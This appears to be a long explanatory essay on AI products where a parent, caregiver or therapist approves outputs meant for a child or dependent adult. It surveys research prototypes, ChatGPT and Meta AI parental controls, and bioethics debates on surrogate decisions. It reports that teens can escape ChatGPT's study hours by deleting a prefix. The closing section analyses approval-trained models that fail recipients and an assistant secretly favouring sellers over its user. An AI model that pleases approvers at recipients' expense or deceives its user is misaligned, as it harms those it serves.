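# Designing AI products where the person approving outputs differs from the person receiving them

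## Who approves, who receives, and how the products are arranged

Some AI products let one person decide what a model may say to someone else or do for them. For example, a parent can decide what a child hears, a family caregiver what reaches a relative with dementia, and a therapist which phrases a speech device offers its owner.

*SET-PAiREd* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a small robot asks a child questions about a picture book. The parent opens the book on a laptop and chooses maths or literacy, and a language model writes a question for each page, with four possible answers, an explanation and a few words of encouragement. Before the child hears any of this, the parent can go through the questions page by page, rewrite one by hand, ask the model for another, or pick a different concept for the question to teach. The robot then reads the questions aloud.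 The researchers took the prototype into the homes of 20 families with children aged three to five.

The parent has real errors to catch. The model was GPT-4o, which newer OpenAI models have long since surpassed. It was weak at counting and locating things in pictures, and it sometimes mistook clothed animals for people. The researchers reduced the errors by writing a description of every page by hand for the model to use. An adult looking at the page would probably spot at once a wrong count that a child still learning to count might miss.

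The parent is the *approver*, the person who can pass, edit or block a model's output before or after it reaches someone else. The child is the *recipient*, the person the output is for and whom it affects. The company that deploys the product (in a prototype, the research team) decides what the approver sees, which controls are on by default and which protections nobody in the family can remove. The model produces the outputs under instructions from the company, from the approver through the product's controls, and often from the recipient. A teenager who types a question into a chatbot, for example, is both its user and the recipient of the answer, and the parent may be in another room or asleep.

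### Four arrangements

Products differ mainly in when the approver gets to act. Under *per-output approval*, each output waits for the approver, who can read and change all of it before the recipient sees it. In the robot prototype, this review is optional. A parent can launch the activity without reading it, and how closely parents checked depended on their time, their energy and their trust in the model. *StoryBuddy* (2022), an earlier chatbot prototype, has a mode for reading to a child while the parent is away. The parent sees a list of every question the model has written, with tick boxes, and can edit the questions and the expected answers. The software ticks the top-ranked question for each page in advance, so a parent who changes nothing approves all the preselected questions. The parent approves only this prepared text. When the child answers, the chatbot judges the answer immediately,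 and no parent reviews that judgement first.

With *advance settings*, the approver sets limits beforehand and does not review individual outputs. The approver uses a menu to change what the model will produce from then on, but has no say over any particular sentence. *ELLA* (2026) describes a home robot that tells stories to build vocabulary and works largely this way. The parent picks a target word, and the system writes the day's four stories around that word and a theme the child likes. During the live conversation, a separate moderation model screens the robot's replies, and if it flags one as unsafe, the system requests a new one.

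Gramms, a commercial app that narrates bedtime stories in a grandparent's cloned voice, goes further in excluding the parent from review, as its developer explains in eSchool News' *Building AI for kids*. A parent consents and sets up the child's profile, and the child's age selects one of three bands (3–5, 6–8 or 9–10) that govern vocabulary, length and how much conflict a plot may contain. Software then checks each finished story against a children's content policy. If a story fails, the family sees a message that the app is generating a new one, with no explanation, because the developer believes no parent should ever see the rejected text. As a result, parents cannot tell whether the filter rejects one story in a thousand or one in five, which would help them decide how far to trust the app.

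An *after-the-fact alert* tells the approver that something concerning has already happened. It comes too late to change the exchange, but the approver can still talk to the recipient, call for help or tighten the settings. On 16 July 2026, Meta began sending such alerts about its chatbot, Meta AI, to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. According to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), an AI system flags conversations in which a teenager may be considering suicide or self-harm, and a person reviews each one before any alert goes out. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and it accepts in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that some will be false alarms. In late October, Bell reported in *Meta will now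 alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026) that alerts were coming to Facebook too, for repeated searches as well as for conversations with Meta AI.

In *shared use*, the approver and the recipient use the product together. The approver hears the output when the recipient does and cannot take it back, but can correct it within seconds and can see the recipient's face. In the prototype that Ho and colleagues built, the parent drags two icons, one for the parent and one for the robot, between a driver's and a co-pilot's position. In the parent-led and robot-led modes, the parent can also hand over single parts of the activity, for instance letting the robot read the page while the parent asks the question. The child can press one of the robot's bumpers to repeat a part and the other to move on. In another mode, the robot does everything. If the parent picks that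 mode and walks away, the arrangement becomes per-output approval if the parent read the questions beforehand, and otherwise there is no review at all.

### What parents can do in ChatGPT and Meta AI

The large consumer chatbots mostly offer parents settings and alerts. Neither ChatGPT nor Meta AI requires a parent to approve an answer before a teenager sees it, and it is hard to see how a live chat could work if every reply had to wait for approval. Anthropic avoids the need for parental approval by restricting its chatbot, Claude, to adults.

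OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT places users in it automatically if they say they are between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes the product as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for these accounts, with no separate model.

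Parental controls begin only when a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. Each teenager can link to one parent at a time. The parent then controls eleven settings, listed in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Three start switched off:

- study mode, which meets schoolwork with hints and guiding questions;
- study hours, which start new chats in study mode at set times;
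- quiet hours, which block ChatGPT altogether at set times.

Of the eight that start switched on, only one is a restriction. It is a filter that reduces graphic content, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. The other seven permit voice, image generation, memory, a health feature, a web browser that ChatGPT operates, internet access for code that it runs, and the use of the teenager's conversations to improve OpenAI's models. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets the filter and the alerts but leaves every feature available.

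The teenager can see these settings but cannot change them while the accounts are linked. Some settings restrict less than their names suggest. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a student can leave study hours by deleting a short prefix from the message box. If a parent turns off the sensitive-content filter, OpenAI still keeps its other protections for teenagers in place. Parents can also ask ChatGPT to change some settings, and must then press Allow or Deny. This is the only approval step in these controls, and it applies to the parent's own request.

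OpenAI has widened the alerts in stages. In a 13 July 2026 update to *Introducing parental controls*, it added notices for when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. The August launch added disordered eating to the existing alerts about self-harm. OpenAI has since begun rolling out notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation, or temporarily suspends an account, over a serious concern about violence. For self-harm and disordered eating, trained reviewers assess the case before the parent is notified. The notice names the type of concern and may point to sources of help, but it never quotes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot supply the transcript. Reviewers who don't know the child therefore assess what the child wrote, while the parent gets only a brief description. The alert may also not arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received none on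 more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer control the settings or receive alerts. The parent's authority in ChatGPT therefore depends on the teenager's continued consent, which is unusual for the parent of a 13-year-old.

Meta gives parents fewer controls but more information about what their teenager discusses. In April, it introduced a tab that shows supervising parents the topics their teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, including those on which the chatbot declined to answer, but not the messages or replies themselves (*Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026). The tab lists at most ten topics, which the teenager can also see (Meta, *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens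 ask*).

The topics parents see are broad. A question about how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him appears as "Relationships". "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery, and the parent sees all of these sub-topics whichever one came up, so a question about a sprained ankle would look the same as one about drugs. Meta presents the list as a way to start a conversation and suggests that parents look through it with their teenager, which would add a little shared use to a product that otherwise has none.

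*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 5 October 2026) reported that Meta was extending the topic list to its standalone chatbot app, and MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the expansion as global. In that app, parents can also move a teenager from the default content level, which Meta models on films rated for ages 13 and up, to a stricter one called Limited Content. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) promised a switch that would turn off AI characters (chatbots with invented personas) while leaving the main assistant available. Teenagers currently have no characters for parents to turn off, because in January 2026 Meta announced a pause on all teenage access to them while it builds a new version.

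Parents have been able to set daily time limits on Meta's apps, down to 15 minutes. Under a settlement that Meta reached with 48 US states in August 2026, Facebook and Instagram would stop at two hours a day for users under 18 unless a parent gives permission to lift the limit. The parent would then approve exceptions instead of imposing rules. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Ortutay (2026) described it in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*.

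### How this differs from ordinary human review

The person who reviews AI output is often the person who will use it. A programmer who accepts a model's code has to run it, and a manager who approves a drafted email sends it under her own name, so both face the consequences of a careless review. Some professionals, such as content moderators, review material for strangers, but their employers train them and check their work. Nobody does that for a parent reviewing output at home. Few researchers have studied family approvers directly, and most of the evidence on how well people review AI output comes from clinics, classrooms and software work, where the reviewer's position is different.

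The approver does not bear the effects of a bad output. If the robot asks a muddled question, it confuses the child, not the parent who approved it. Parents usually care about this a lot, probably more than any moderator would, but they can respond only to what they notice, and these products are often meant to let them be somewhere else. When Ho and colleagues asked parents for examples of having the skill and energy to help their child learn but not the time, one father described having well-behaved children and a lawn to mow. If he approves the robot's questions at lunch and mows while it asks them, he never finds out which ones bored or upset his children, so he knows no more at the next review than he did at the last.

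Approvers may also have their own interests. The same father's other examples included needing a rest while his partner made dinner, and whining children when he had to be at work. On an evening like that, a story that keeps a child quiet for twenty minutes helps the parent regardless of what it teaches. Parents' interests can conflict more openly with those of older children, as when a parent turns on study mode so that a teenager will work through the algebra, but the teenager wants the answer before bed. Companies also benefit from giving parents controls, because each one shifts work from the company to parents. Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, made a similar complaint about the Meta settlement. Ortutay reported that he thought it relied too heavily on tools for parents and restricted too few harmful features outright.

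Lastly, the recipient may not know that anyone is reviewing. Teenagers on ChatGPT have to agree to the link and can look up which controls apply to them. A four-year-old can't tell a question her mother rewrote from one the model wrote, and a person with dementia may have agreed to a caregiver's review and since forgotten it. Recipients who don't know about the review cannot object to an edit or ask what the original was. Those who do know can adapt. For example, a teenager who doesn't want "Health and Well-being" to appear on the family's list can ask a different chatbot.

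## Whose preferences should count

A parent who turns on study mode and a teenager who wants the answer before bed cannot both get their way, so whoever designs the product has to favour one of them. Philosophers, doctors and judges have argued over a similar problem for decades, mostly about medical treatment for people who cannot decide for themselves. Their debate suggests five answers for a model that works for both an approver and a recipient:

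- *The approver's instructions*: the model does what the approver tells it, whatever the recipient wants.
- *The recipient's present wishes*: the model does what the recipient now asks for or visibly wants.
- *Substituted judgment*: the model does what the recipient would choose in this situation if able to make the decision.
- *Best interests*: the model does what is good for the recipient, whatever he or she would have chosen.
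- *Supported decision-making*: the model helps the recipient to understand the options and reach a decision, and then acts on that decision.

A product can combine these approaches. For example, it can let a parent decide what a child sees without specifying how the parent should decide. A father who blocks a topic may be thinking of what is good for his son, or of what his son would want if the boy understood more.

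The choice is hard only when the recipient cannot make the decision alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists roughly agree that doctors must defer to a patient who has the capacity to make the decision in question. Many people who speak through a device have that capacity. If a woman with motor neurone disease types with her eyes but can still make her own decisions, a therapist may vet her phrases only as far as she permits. Capacity also depends on the decision. Someone who can no longer weigh up an operation may still be able to choose her own music, so a daughter who rightly manages her mother's medical reminders is not automatically entitled to manage her playlist.

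### Obeying the approver

The best-developed argument for following the approver's preferences concerns relatives of adult patients. In *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, Brock (1996) argues that someone has to decide for a patient who cannot, and that a close relative should do so because they usually know the patient best and care most about him.

The premise about knowledge is doubtful, because relatives predict patients' choices correctly only about 68% of the time, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007). Brock knew of similar findings and replied that nobody had shown doctors or court-appointed guardians to do any better. That reply is weaker for a product used at home, where it is often possible to ask the recipient, than in a hospital, where the alternative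 to the relative is often a doctor who has only recently met the patient.

The premise about caring also has exceptions. Dresser (2004), in *Treatment Decisions for Dementia Patients*, points out that relatives may demand burdensome treatment out of guilt, or refuse treatment to end their own ordeal. Brock argues that a relative who decides seriously against the patient's important wishes or interests loses the authority to decide, and that the doctors or other relatives should then try to have someone else take over. Few people who approve AI outputs at home have anyone watching them in this way. The company is the most likely to take on that role, and OpenAI already does something a little like it when it keeps its other protections for teenagers after a parent turns off the content filter.

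Another ground Brock gives for the relative's authority is that the patient may have chosen the relative. In the United States, a person can sign a durable power of attorney for health care, naming someone to decide if she becomes unable to. Brock argues that signing it gives the chosen person a right to decide and is more than evidence of whom she would have wanted. Someone newly diagnosed with dementia could similarly appoint the person who will approve her AI assistant's outputs. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, recommended naming a proxy in nearly every case. It was much more doubtful about detailed instructions for future care, which it thought were often unwise or ineffective.

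Brock also thinks relatives are entitled to take part in the decision because they have to live with it. A daughter who shares a flat with her father has a stake in whether his assistant reads the news aloud at four in the morning. But this reason is hard to reconcile with the argument from knowledge and concern, which implies that her sleep should count only as much as her father would have counted it.

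A four-year-old has not chosen her parents as approvers, so their authority needs another basis. Dresser discusses an argument by Michael and David Benatar that parents may act on their religious and cultural values in having a baby boy circumcised, even if the procedure does not clearly serve his best interests. The Benatars would not let parents refuse him pain relief. This seems the most defensible version of obeying the approver. Parents can make many choices without anyone else's agreement, but some treatment of the child is ruled out whatever they say. A parent could clearly have a robot tell only Bible stories, but could not have it tell an asthmatic child that she doesn't need her inhaler.

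### What the recipient wants now

The familiar argument for deferring to the recipient is that people generally know their own interests best, so they do better over time if others let them choose. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this the evidentiary view. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he doubts that the premise holds for someone with serious dementia, whose wishes may reverse between one lucid spell and the next. He also thinks it fails to explain why we respect the choices of competent adults. We let people smoke even if they would rather not be smokers, and we let patients turn down treatment so that someone else can have it, although neither the smokers nor the patients believe the choice is good for them.

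Dworkin's own explanation, which he calls the integrity view, is that choosing lets people shape their lives by their own values. On this view, people have the right to decide if they have a general capacity to live by a coherent set of values, even if they use it poorly. A mildly confused man keeps the right if his choices are fairly stable and fit the life he has led, but loses it if his demands systematically contradict one another. Others must then still act for his good, and use his preferences to help work out what that is, but they no longer have to follow a choice that harms him.

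The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that this standard is too demanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she values simply being able to control one's own experience by choosing. A man who cannot say what his life has been about can still want the window open, and it matters that someone opens it because he asked. Dworkin's defenders answer that choices expressing a person's values have far greater moral weight than choices expressing a passing preference. They may be right about life-saving treatment, but most of what an assistant does for someone with dementia is closer to opening the window, such as playing a song again or stopping a story. Such requests usually don't conflict with any deeper value, and when they don't, the assistant should follow the person's present wish.

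### The usual order in medicine

When an adult patient lacks the capacity to decide, doctors and courts usually work through three steps. They first follow any *advance directive*, which is a set of instructions the patient left while still able to decide. Without a directive, the proxy uses substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values, or the patient was never able to decide, the proxy uses the best-interests standard.

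The directive comes first because it records a decision the patient made, so the proxy has less to guess. Substituted judgment is based on the idea that we ought to respect people's own decisions even after they lose the capacity to make them, and that we can do so by working out what they would have decided. In the 1976 case of Karen Quinlan, who was permanently unconscious, a New Jersey court asked what she would choose if she were "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understood that her condition would return.

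The last premise of that argument has drawn two objections. Critics Dresser cites think the test is so flexible that relatives can pass off their own values as the patient's. They would forbid using it to serve other people at the expense of the patient's basic interests, which in effect makes best interests a minimum standard. Dworkin objects that even an honest reconstruction of the patient's choice is someone else's decision. He thinks autonomy means being the author of one's life, and that relatives who infer from a man's love of sport that he would not want to live disabled are writing part of it for him. He treats such inferences only as evidence about the patient's interests. His objection would apply equally to a model that had read twenty years of someone's messages, because even if it predicted her answer better than her children could, she would not have given that answer herself.

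The argument for best interests is simpler. If there is no choice to respect or reconstruct, the duty to do the person good remains. But someone else must judge what is good for that person, and healthy people often rate life with an illness or disability lower than those living it do. According to Dresser, this is why most scholars and legal authorities treat best interests as a last resort. Some proposals would rely instead on the judgement of people who have been seriously ill or injured themselves.

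Judges have also disagreed over what counts. In the 1985 *Conroy* case, the New Jersey Supreme Court required severe, unavoidable pain before doctors could stop treatment on this ground alone. Justice Handler objected that this made pain the only measure of a patient's interests and left out humiliation and loss of dignity. Product designers face a milder form of this disagreement. Suppose a retired judge with dementia enjoys it when her AI assistant talks to her like a toddler. Her son has a reason to change the setting if her dignity counts even when she cannot perceive the slight, but not if only her feelings count.

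In practice, many decisions rest on the last resort, the patient's best interests. Few patients have directives, Dresser notes, and most of those directives only name a proxy. The steps are also not always separate. UK law combines substituted judgment with best interests, as Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020) point out in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps the usual order, which has no separate step for present wishes, but it requires a proxy who reaches best interests to give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise.

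### Margo

The order assumes that the person who wrote the directive and the patient want compatible things. Margo is the standard case in which they don't. She was a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who was visited by a medical student, Andrew Firlik. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) recounts that she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and seemed unable to remember names, and that Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin added an imaginary detail: years earlier, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) supposes that she then catches a pneumonia that simple antibiotics would cure. Should her doctors withhold them?

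Dworkin argued that they should, for the sake of both her autonomy and her good.

Dworkin's argument from autonomy goes back to his 1986 paper, where he imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs while in his right mind, the doctors should give him the blood, because he has changed his decision. But suppose an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled when he recovers and learns that he received it. Dworkin thinks the doctors would then violate his autonomy by giving it. He denies that the later regret explains the difference, since we would give blood to the lucid man even if we were sure he would regret it tomorrow. He argues instead that only someone with the capacity for autonomy can cancel an autonomous decision. Margo has lost that capacity and will not recover it, so her directive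 stands. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*. He admits that the conclusion is austere and that people may have other reasons for treating a patient who pleads to live, but he insists that treating the patient would override the patient's autonomy.

The argument about her good depends on two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in having experiences one enjoys and avoiding those one doesn't. *Critical interests* are interests in the things one values coming about, whether or not one experiences them. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve it for his sake after he dies. Margo's paintings and her novel serve her experiential interests. Her wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical interest, and Dworkin holds that such interests matter more and remain hers after she has forgotten them. Prolonging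 her life would therefore be bad for her overall, even though she is enjoying it.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, has opposed this view since the 1980s. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) argues that directives should not always prevail when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. One of her objections is that treatment can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving interests that a patient no longer has. Dworkin uses the example of the sailor's boat to answer that we can still act on what someone cared about in the past.

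Another objection is that people writing directives may misjudge how they will feel later. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) reports psychological research finding that people overestimate how miserable illness and injury will make them. Patients with dementia often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. This seriously weakens a directive based on fear of suffering, but it is less of a problem for the directive of a woman who foresaw that she might be content and found that prospect degrading.

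Dresser also questions whether the patient is the same person who wrote the directive. If personal identity depends on continuous memory and character, severe dementia may leave a new person in the old one's body, and nobody has the right to refuse antibiotics for a stranger. Dworkin believed that identity survives dementia, but he conceded that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. Brock replies that even if continuity is a matter of degree, there may be good policy reasons to require only a little of it, because otherwise hardly anyone could plan for dementia.

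Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, accepts much of Dworkin's framework but argues that patients like Margo can still form critical interests. She distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it. In Carter's summary, people who value something think they are right to value it, tie their self-respect to it, and care about it apart from any experience it brings. Valuing in this sense doesn't require a view of one's life as a whole. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may value helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks that the patient's present values then have authority, and that the proxy should work out how to act on them.

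Carter constructs a reply on Dworkin's behalf, that values expressed in dementia are not genuine, much as we would not hold someone to convictions announced under a hallucinogenic drug. Carter rejects this reply because it measures genuineness by how well a value fits a coherent life story, and illness, bereavement and ordinary changes of heart break up most people's stories. The drug comparison is also weak because the drug wears off, and a value that someone has held for three years of dementia seems much more her own than one she held for an evening.

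The stakes in a product are usually lower than Margo's life, but the three positions still lead to different settings. Imagine a woman who always said she wanted the truth, however painful. She now has dementia, and every afternoon she asks her voice assistant when her husband, who died six years ago, will be home. Dworkin's argument from autonomy would not apply unless she had made an actual decision about this situation, but her critical interest in honesty would favour telling her. Dresser's approach would favour sparing her if each telling brings fresh grief that she cannot retain or learn from. Under Jaworska's, the daughter who sets up the assistant would find out what her mother values now. If the mother gets angry when people evade her question, honesty may still matter to her. If she settles as soon as someone talks about her husband, she may want company, and the assistant could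 ask her how they met. For everyday outputs, Jaworska's account seems the most useful of the three because it gives the approver something to look for in the recipient's current behaviour.

### Children and the open future

A child has never been competent to make the decision, so there is no earlier choice to follow, and under the usual order the proxy goes straight to the child's best interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a girl who cannot weigh up a complicated treatment may still care enormously about dancing, and a proxy who ignores this will misjudge what is good for her. Her point of view should count but not settle the judgement, because she may not realise that something she wants would ruin other things she cares about.

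A child's preferences can compete with those of the adult she will become. In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that some of a child's rights are held in trust until she can exercise them. A baby cannot yet exercise a right to walk down the street, but anyone who cuts off his legs violates that right in advance. Similarly, Feinberg argued, a child will have the right as an adult to choose her own religion, work and way of life, so her parents should not close off too many of those choices before she is old enough to make them.

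Critics reply that every upbringing closes off options. A child who spends ten years at the piano does not spend them at gymnastics, and parents who tried to keep every option open would raise a dabbler. Feinberg recognised this difficulty, and also saw that parents cannot simply ask what the future adult would want, because what she wants will depend partly on how they raise her. His principle is more useful as a ban on closing off important options than as an instruction to keep every option open. Setting a reading robot to teach literacy rather than maths does not close off an important option, but having every assistant in the house deny for twelve years that other religions have any reasonable followers might.

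Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, obliges states to respect parents' right and duty to guide their child "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". The guidance should decrease as the child becomes able to exercise her rights herself. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and requires others to give them due weight according to her age and maturity. It does not give her the right to decide. The convention binds states, not parents or companies, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. As a standard for products, it would still count against a control that works identically for a child of 13 and one of 17.

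English law went further for medical treatment. In 1980, a government circular advised doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without telling her parents. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, went to court to have the advice declared unlawful. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1985, by three to two. Lord Scarman held that the parent's right to decide yields once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind. This capacity is now known as *Gillick competence*. It depends on the child and the decision, so a girl of 14 may be competent to consent to one treatment but not another. Lord Scarman required a girl seeking contraception to understand the moral and family questions and the emotional risks, as well as how contraception works.

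Lord Fraser said a doctor could give a girl contraception without telling her parents only under certain conditions. She had to understand the advice, and the doctor had to have failed to persuade her to tell them. She also had to be likely to have sex with or without contraception, her physical or mental health had to be likely to suffer without it, and her best interests had to require the doctor to proceed. Neither her present wishes nor her best interests were enough alone. Later courts limited the right. In 1992, the Court of Appeal authorised treatment that a 16-year-old girl with anorexia had refused, so a young person's consent can carry more weight than her refusal.

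### Disabled adults and supported decision-making

Many disabled people object to the assumption behind the usual order, which is that a person who cannot decide alone needs somebody else to decide. The case for supported decision-making rests on the premises that disability does not take away a person's right to run her own life and that nobody decides entirely alone. Most of us take a friend to the car dealer or ask a doctor to explain the form again. Many people who cannot decide unaided can decide with the right help, so others should provide that help before they consider taking over the decision. A therapist following this approach would help a young man choose the phrases for his speech device instead of choosing them for him. She would show him what is available, work out with him what he wants to be able to say, and add the swear words if he asks for them.

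The premise that help is enough overlooks that a supporter who explains the options can also steer the person's choice. If the only test is whether the person ends up agreeing, a patient manipulator passes it. Jaworska's distinction between valuing and wanting suggests a better test, which is whether the supporter helps the person act on his own values. A man with dementia may badly want a new truck without seeing that it would use up money he has put aside for his grandchildren, whose security he cares about much more. A supporter who reminds him of them passes this test, while one who talks him into lending her the money fails it. But if he cannot be talked out of the truck, someone has to either let him buy it or overrule him, and overruling him goes beyond support.

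Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, made this a dispute about international law. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. States must give them access to the support they need to use that capacity, and must ensure that measures concerning it respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

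The committee that monitors the convention concluded in 2014 that states must abolish substitute decision-making, which it defined as systems that remove a person's legal capacity, let someone else appoint a decision-maker against her will, and base decisions on her supposed best interests. If a serious effort fails to establish what she wants, supporters should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Canada and Australia had already declared, when they ratified the convention, that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

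The text of Article 12 partly supports each side. If legal capacity is equal in all aspects of life, it is difficult to see how a guardian could hold it for a disabled adult. But the article also requires safeguards in proportion to how far a measure affects the person's rights, and requires measures to last for the shortest time possible. Those requirements would be odd if the drafters had expected no measure to restrict anyone. The committee's interpretation carries weight but does not bind states. The two sides disagree less about a woman who can express nothing, because the committee's fallback, the best interpretation of her will, is very close to substituted judgment. They disagree more about a man who clearly wants something that others believe will harm him. The committee would not let others overrule him for his own good, but most guardianship laws would.

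### A 15-year-old asks about contraception

Suppose a mother has set her 15-year-old daughter's assistant to decline questions about sex and to tell the mother when she asks one. The daughter, who has a boyfriend her own age, asks how the contraceptive pill works and whether she could get it without her mother finding out. She also asks the assistant to keep the question private.

An assistant that follows the approver's instructions declines and notifies the mother. But if the girl is owed some minimum protection that those instructions can't override, a small change in the facts may bring it into play. If the girl had had unprotected sex the night before, emergency contraceptive pills would work only if she took them within a few days. A refusal would then deprive her of something her mother could not give back later, and even a strong believer in parental authority might want the assistant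 to tell her to see a pharmacist or a doctor that day.

If her present wishes decide what the assistant does, it answers her question and tells nobody. It would do the same if she asked how to use up a friend's leftover pills.

On the usual view, substituted judgment does not apply to someone who has never had the capacity to decide. It is also unnecessary if the girl is Gillick competent, because the decision is then hers. If she falls between these cases, the assistant could consider what she would choose if she understood everything relevant. She would surely want to know that the pill does not protect her against sexually transmitted infections, though she did not ask. It is much harder to say whether she would want her mother to know if she were better informed, because that depends on the mother, whom the girl knows better than the assistant does.

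Answering is also in the girl's best interests, since an unplanned pregnancy at 15 could limit her future more than most things her parents might forbid. An assistant modelled on Lord Fraser's conditions would encourage her to talk to her mother and, if she would not, would help her anyway. If the boyfriend were 24, the same standard would reverse the outcome, because an adult ought to know about that whatever the girl wants. The mother may also disagree about what is good for her daughter. If she believes that sex before marriage is gravely wrong, her discretion as a parent allows her to teach her daughter that and to ask the assistant not to contradict her. It is harder to see how that discretion could extend to keeping the girl ignorant of how to avoid a pregnancy.

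Besides answering her question, an assistant that supports her decision might ask whether she wants to have sex at all or feels that she has to, explain the methods, tell her what a clinic would ask, and offer to help her plan a conversation with her mother. Unlike an assistant acting in her best interests, it would take no further action if she decided against both the clinic and the conversation. The disability convention's case for leaving the decision entirely to the person concerns adults, and the children's convention gives a 15-year-old's views only due weight. An assistant for teenagers could therefore adopt the method and still keep some power to alert an adult.

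Only plain obedience to the mother leaves the girl without an answer, and the five answers disagree more sharply about the notification. The Gillick ruling is of limited help here because it relied on a doctor who could talk to the girl in person and judge how much she understood. An assistant has her messages and perhaps an estimate of her age, which would be the same for any other 15-year-old. Meta's weekly topic list amounts to a compromise that none of the five answers recommends. The mother would probably see that her daughter had asked about a topic under "Health and Well-being" and would have to decide whether to ask her about it.

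## Why a model that aims at approval can fail the recipient

Suppose a company chooses, from the five standards, the one that puts the recipient's interests first. It still needs feedback to train the model on. AI companies commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. In a product with an approver, the easiest rating to collect is the approver's decision to pass or block a draft. The product can log every such decision, while what a four-year-old got out of a story goes unrecorded. Training on the log produces a model that is good at winning approval, which helps the recipient only to the extent that the approver notices and wants what is good for the recipient.

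### One person in two roles

Research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, has mostly assumed that whoever instructs or rates the model is also the person it should benefit. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed the influential standard that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the interface they built, the person who asks for help with a task also judges the answer, by reading two replies and picking the more helpful and honest one.

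The same assumption appears in legal writing. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes alignment as ensuring that software does what its user wants. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as a broker selling someone's house. In the standard American definition, the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The principal is therefore both the person who gives the orders and the person who should benefit. But when a parent sets up a reading robot for a child, the parent gives the orders and the child should benefit.

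Askell and colleagues recognise that helping a user can harm other people, which gives the recipient some protection. But avoiding harm isn't enough when the product exists to serve the recipient. A therapist might fill a young man's speech device with polite phrases about meals and the weather. The phrases harm nobody and are what the therapist asked for, but he still can't use the device to tell his brother to get lost.

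*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping assistant whose deploying company has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Models generally give a company's instructions priority over the user's, so the assistant works partly for the company, which is disloyal to the shopper under agency law. A parent's settings may also reach the model as instructions that outrank the child's requests, yet hardly anyone would call a bedtime limit disloyal. The difference is that the parent sets the limit for the child's sake, or should. A model that simply follows the higher-ranking instruction will treat both cases the same way.

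*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that an AI agent usually answers to several people and organisations, and that deciding whose interests come first is partly a question of governance. It also distinguishes a *corrigible* agent, which accepts correction from people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. A child's assistant should presumably be corrigible to the parent but not submissive. Building one first requires deciding how far the parent's authority extends.

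### Accounts with more than one party

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They list six such failures:

- the assistant over the user
- the assistant over society
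- the user over society
- the developer over the user
- the developer over society
- society over the user

They also include harm to the user or society that benefits nobody, such as an accident. They would judge what is disproportionate by principles that a society has reached through fair deliberation. Such principles could set the minimum protections that an approver cannot remove.

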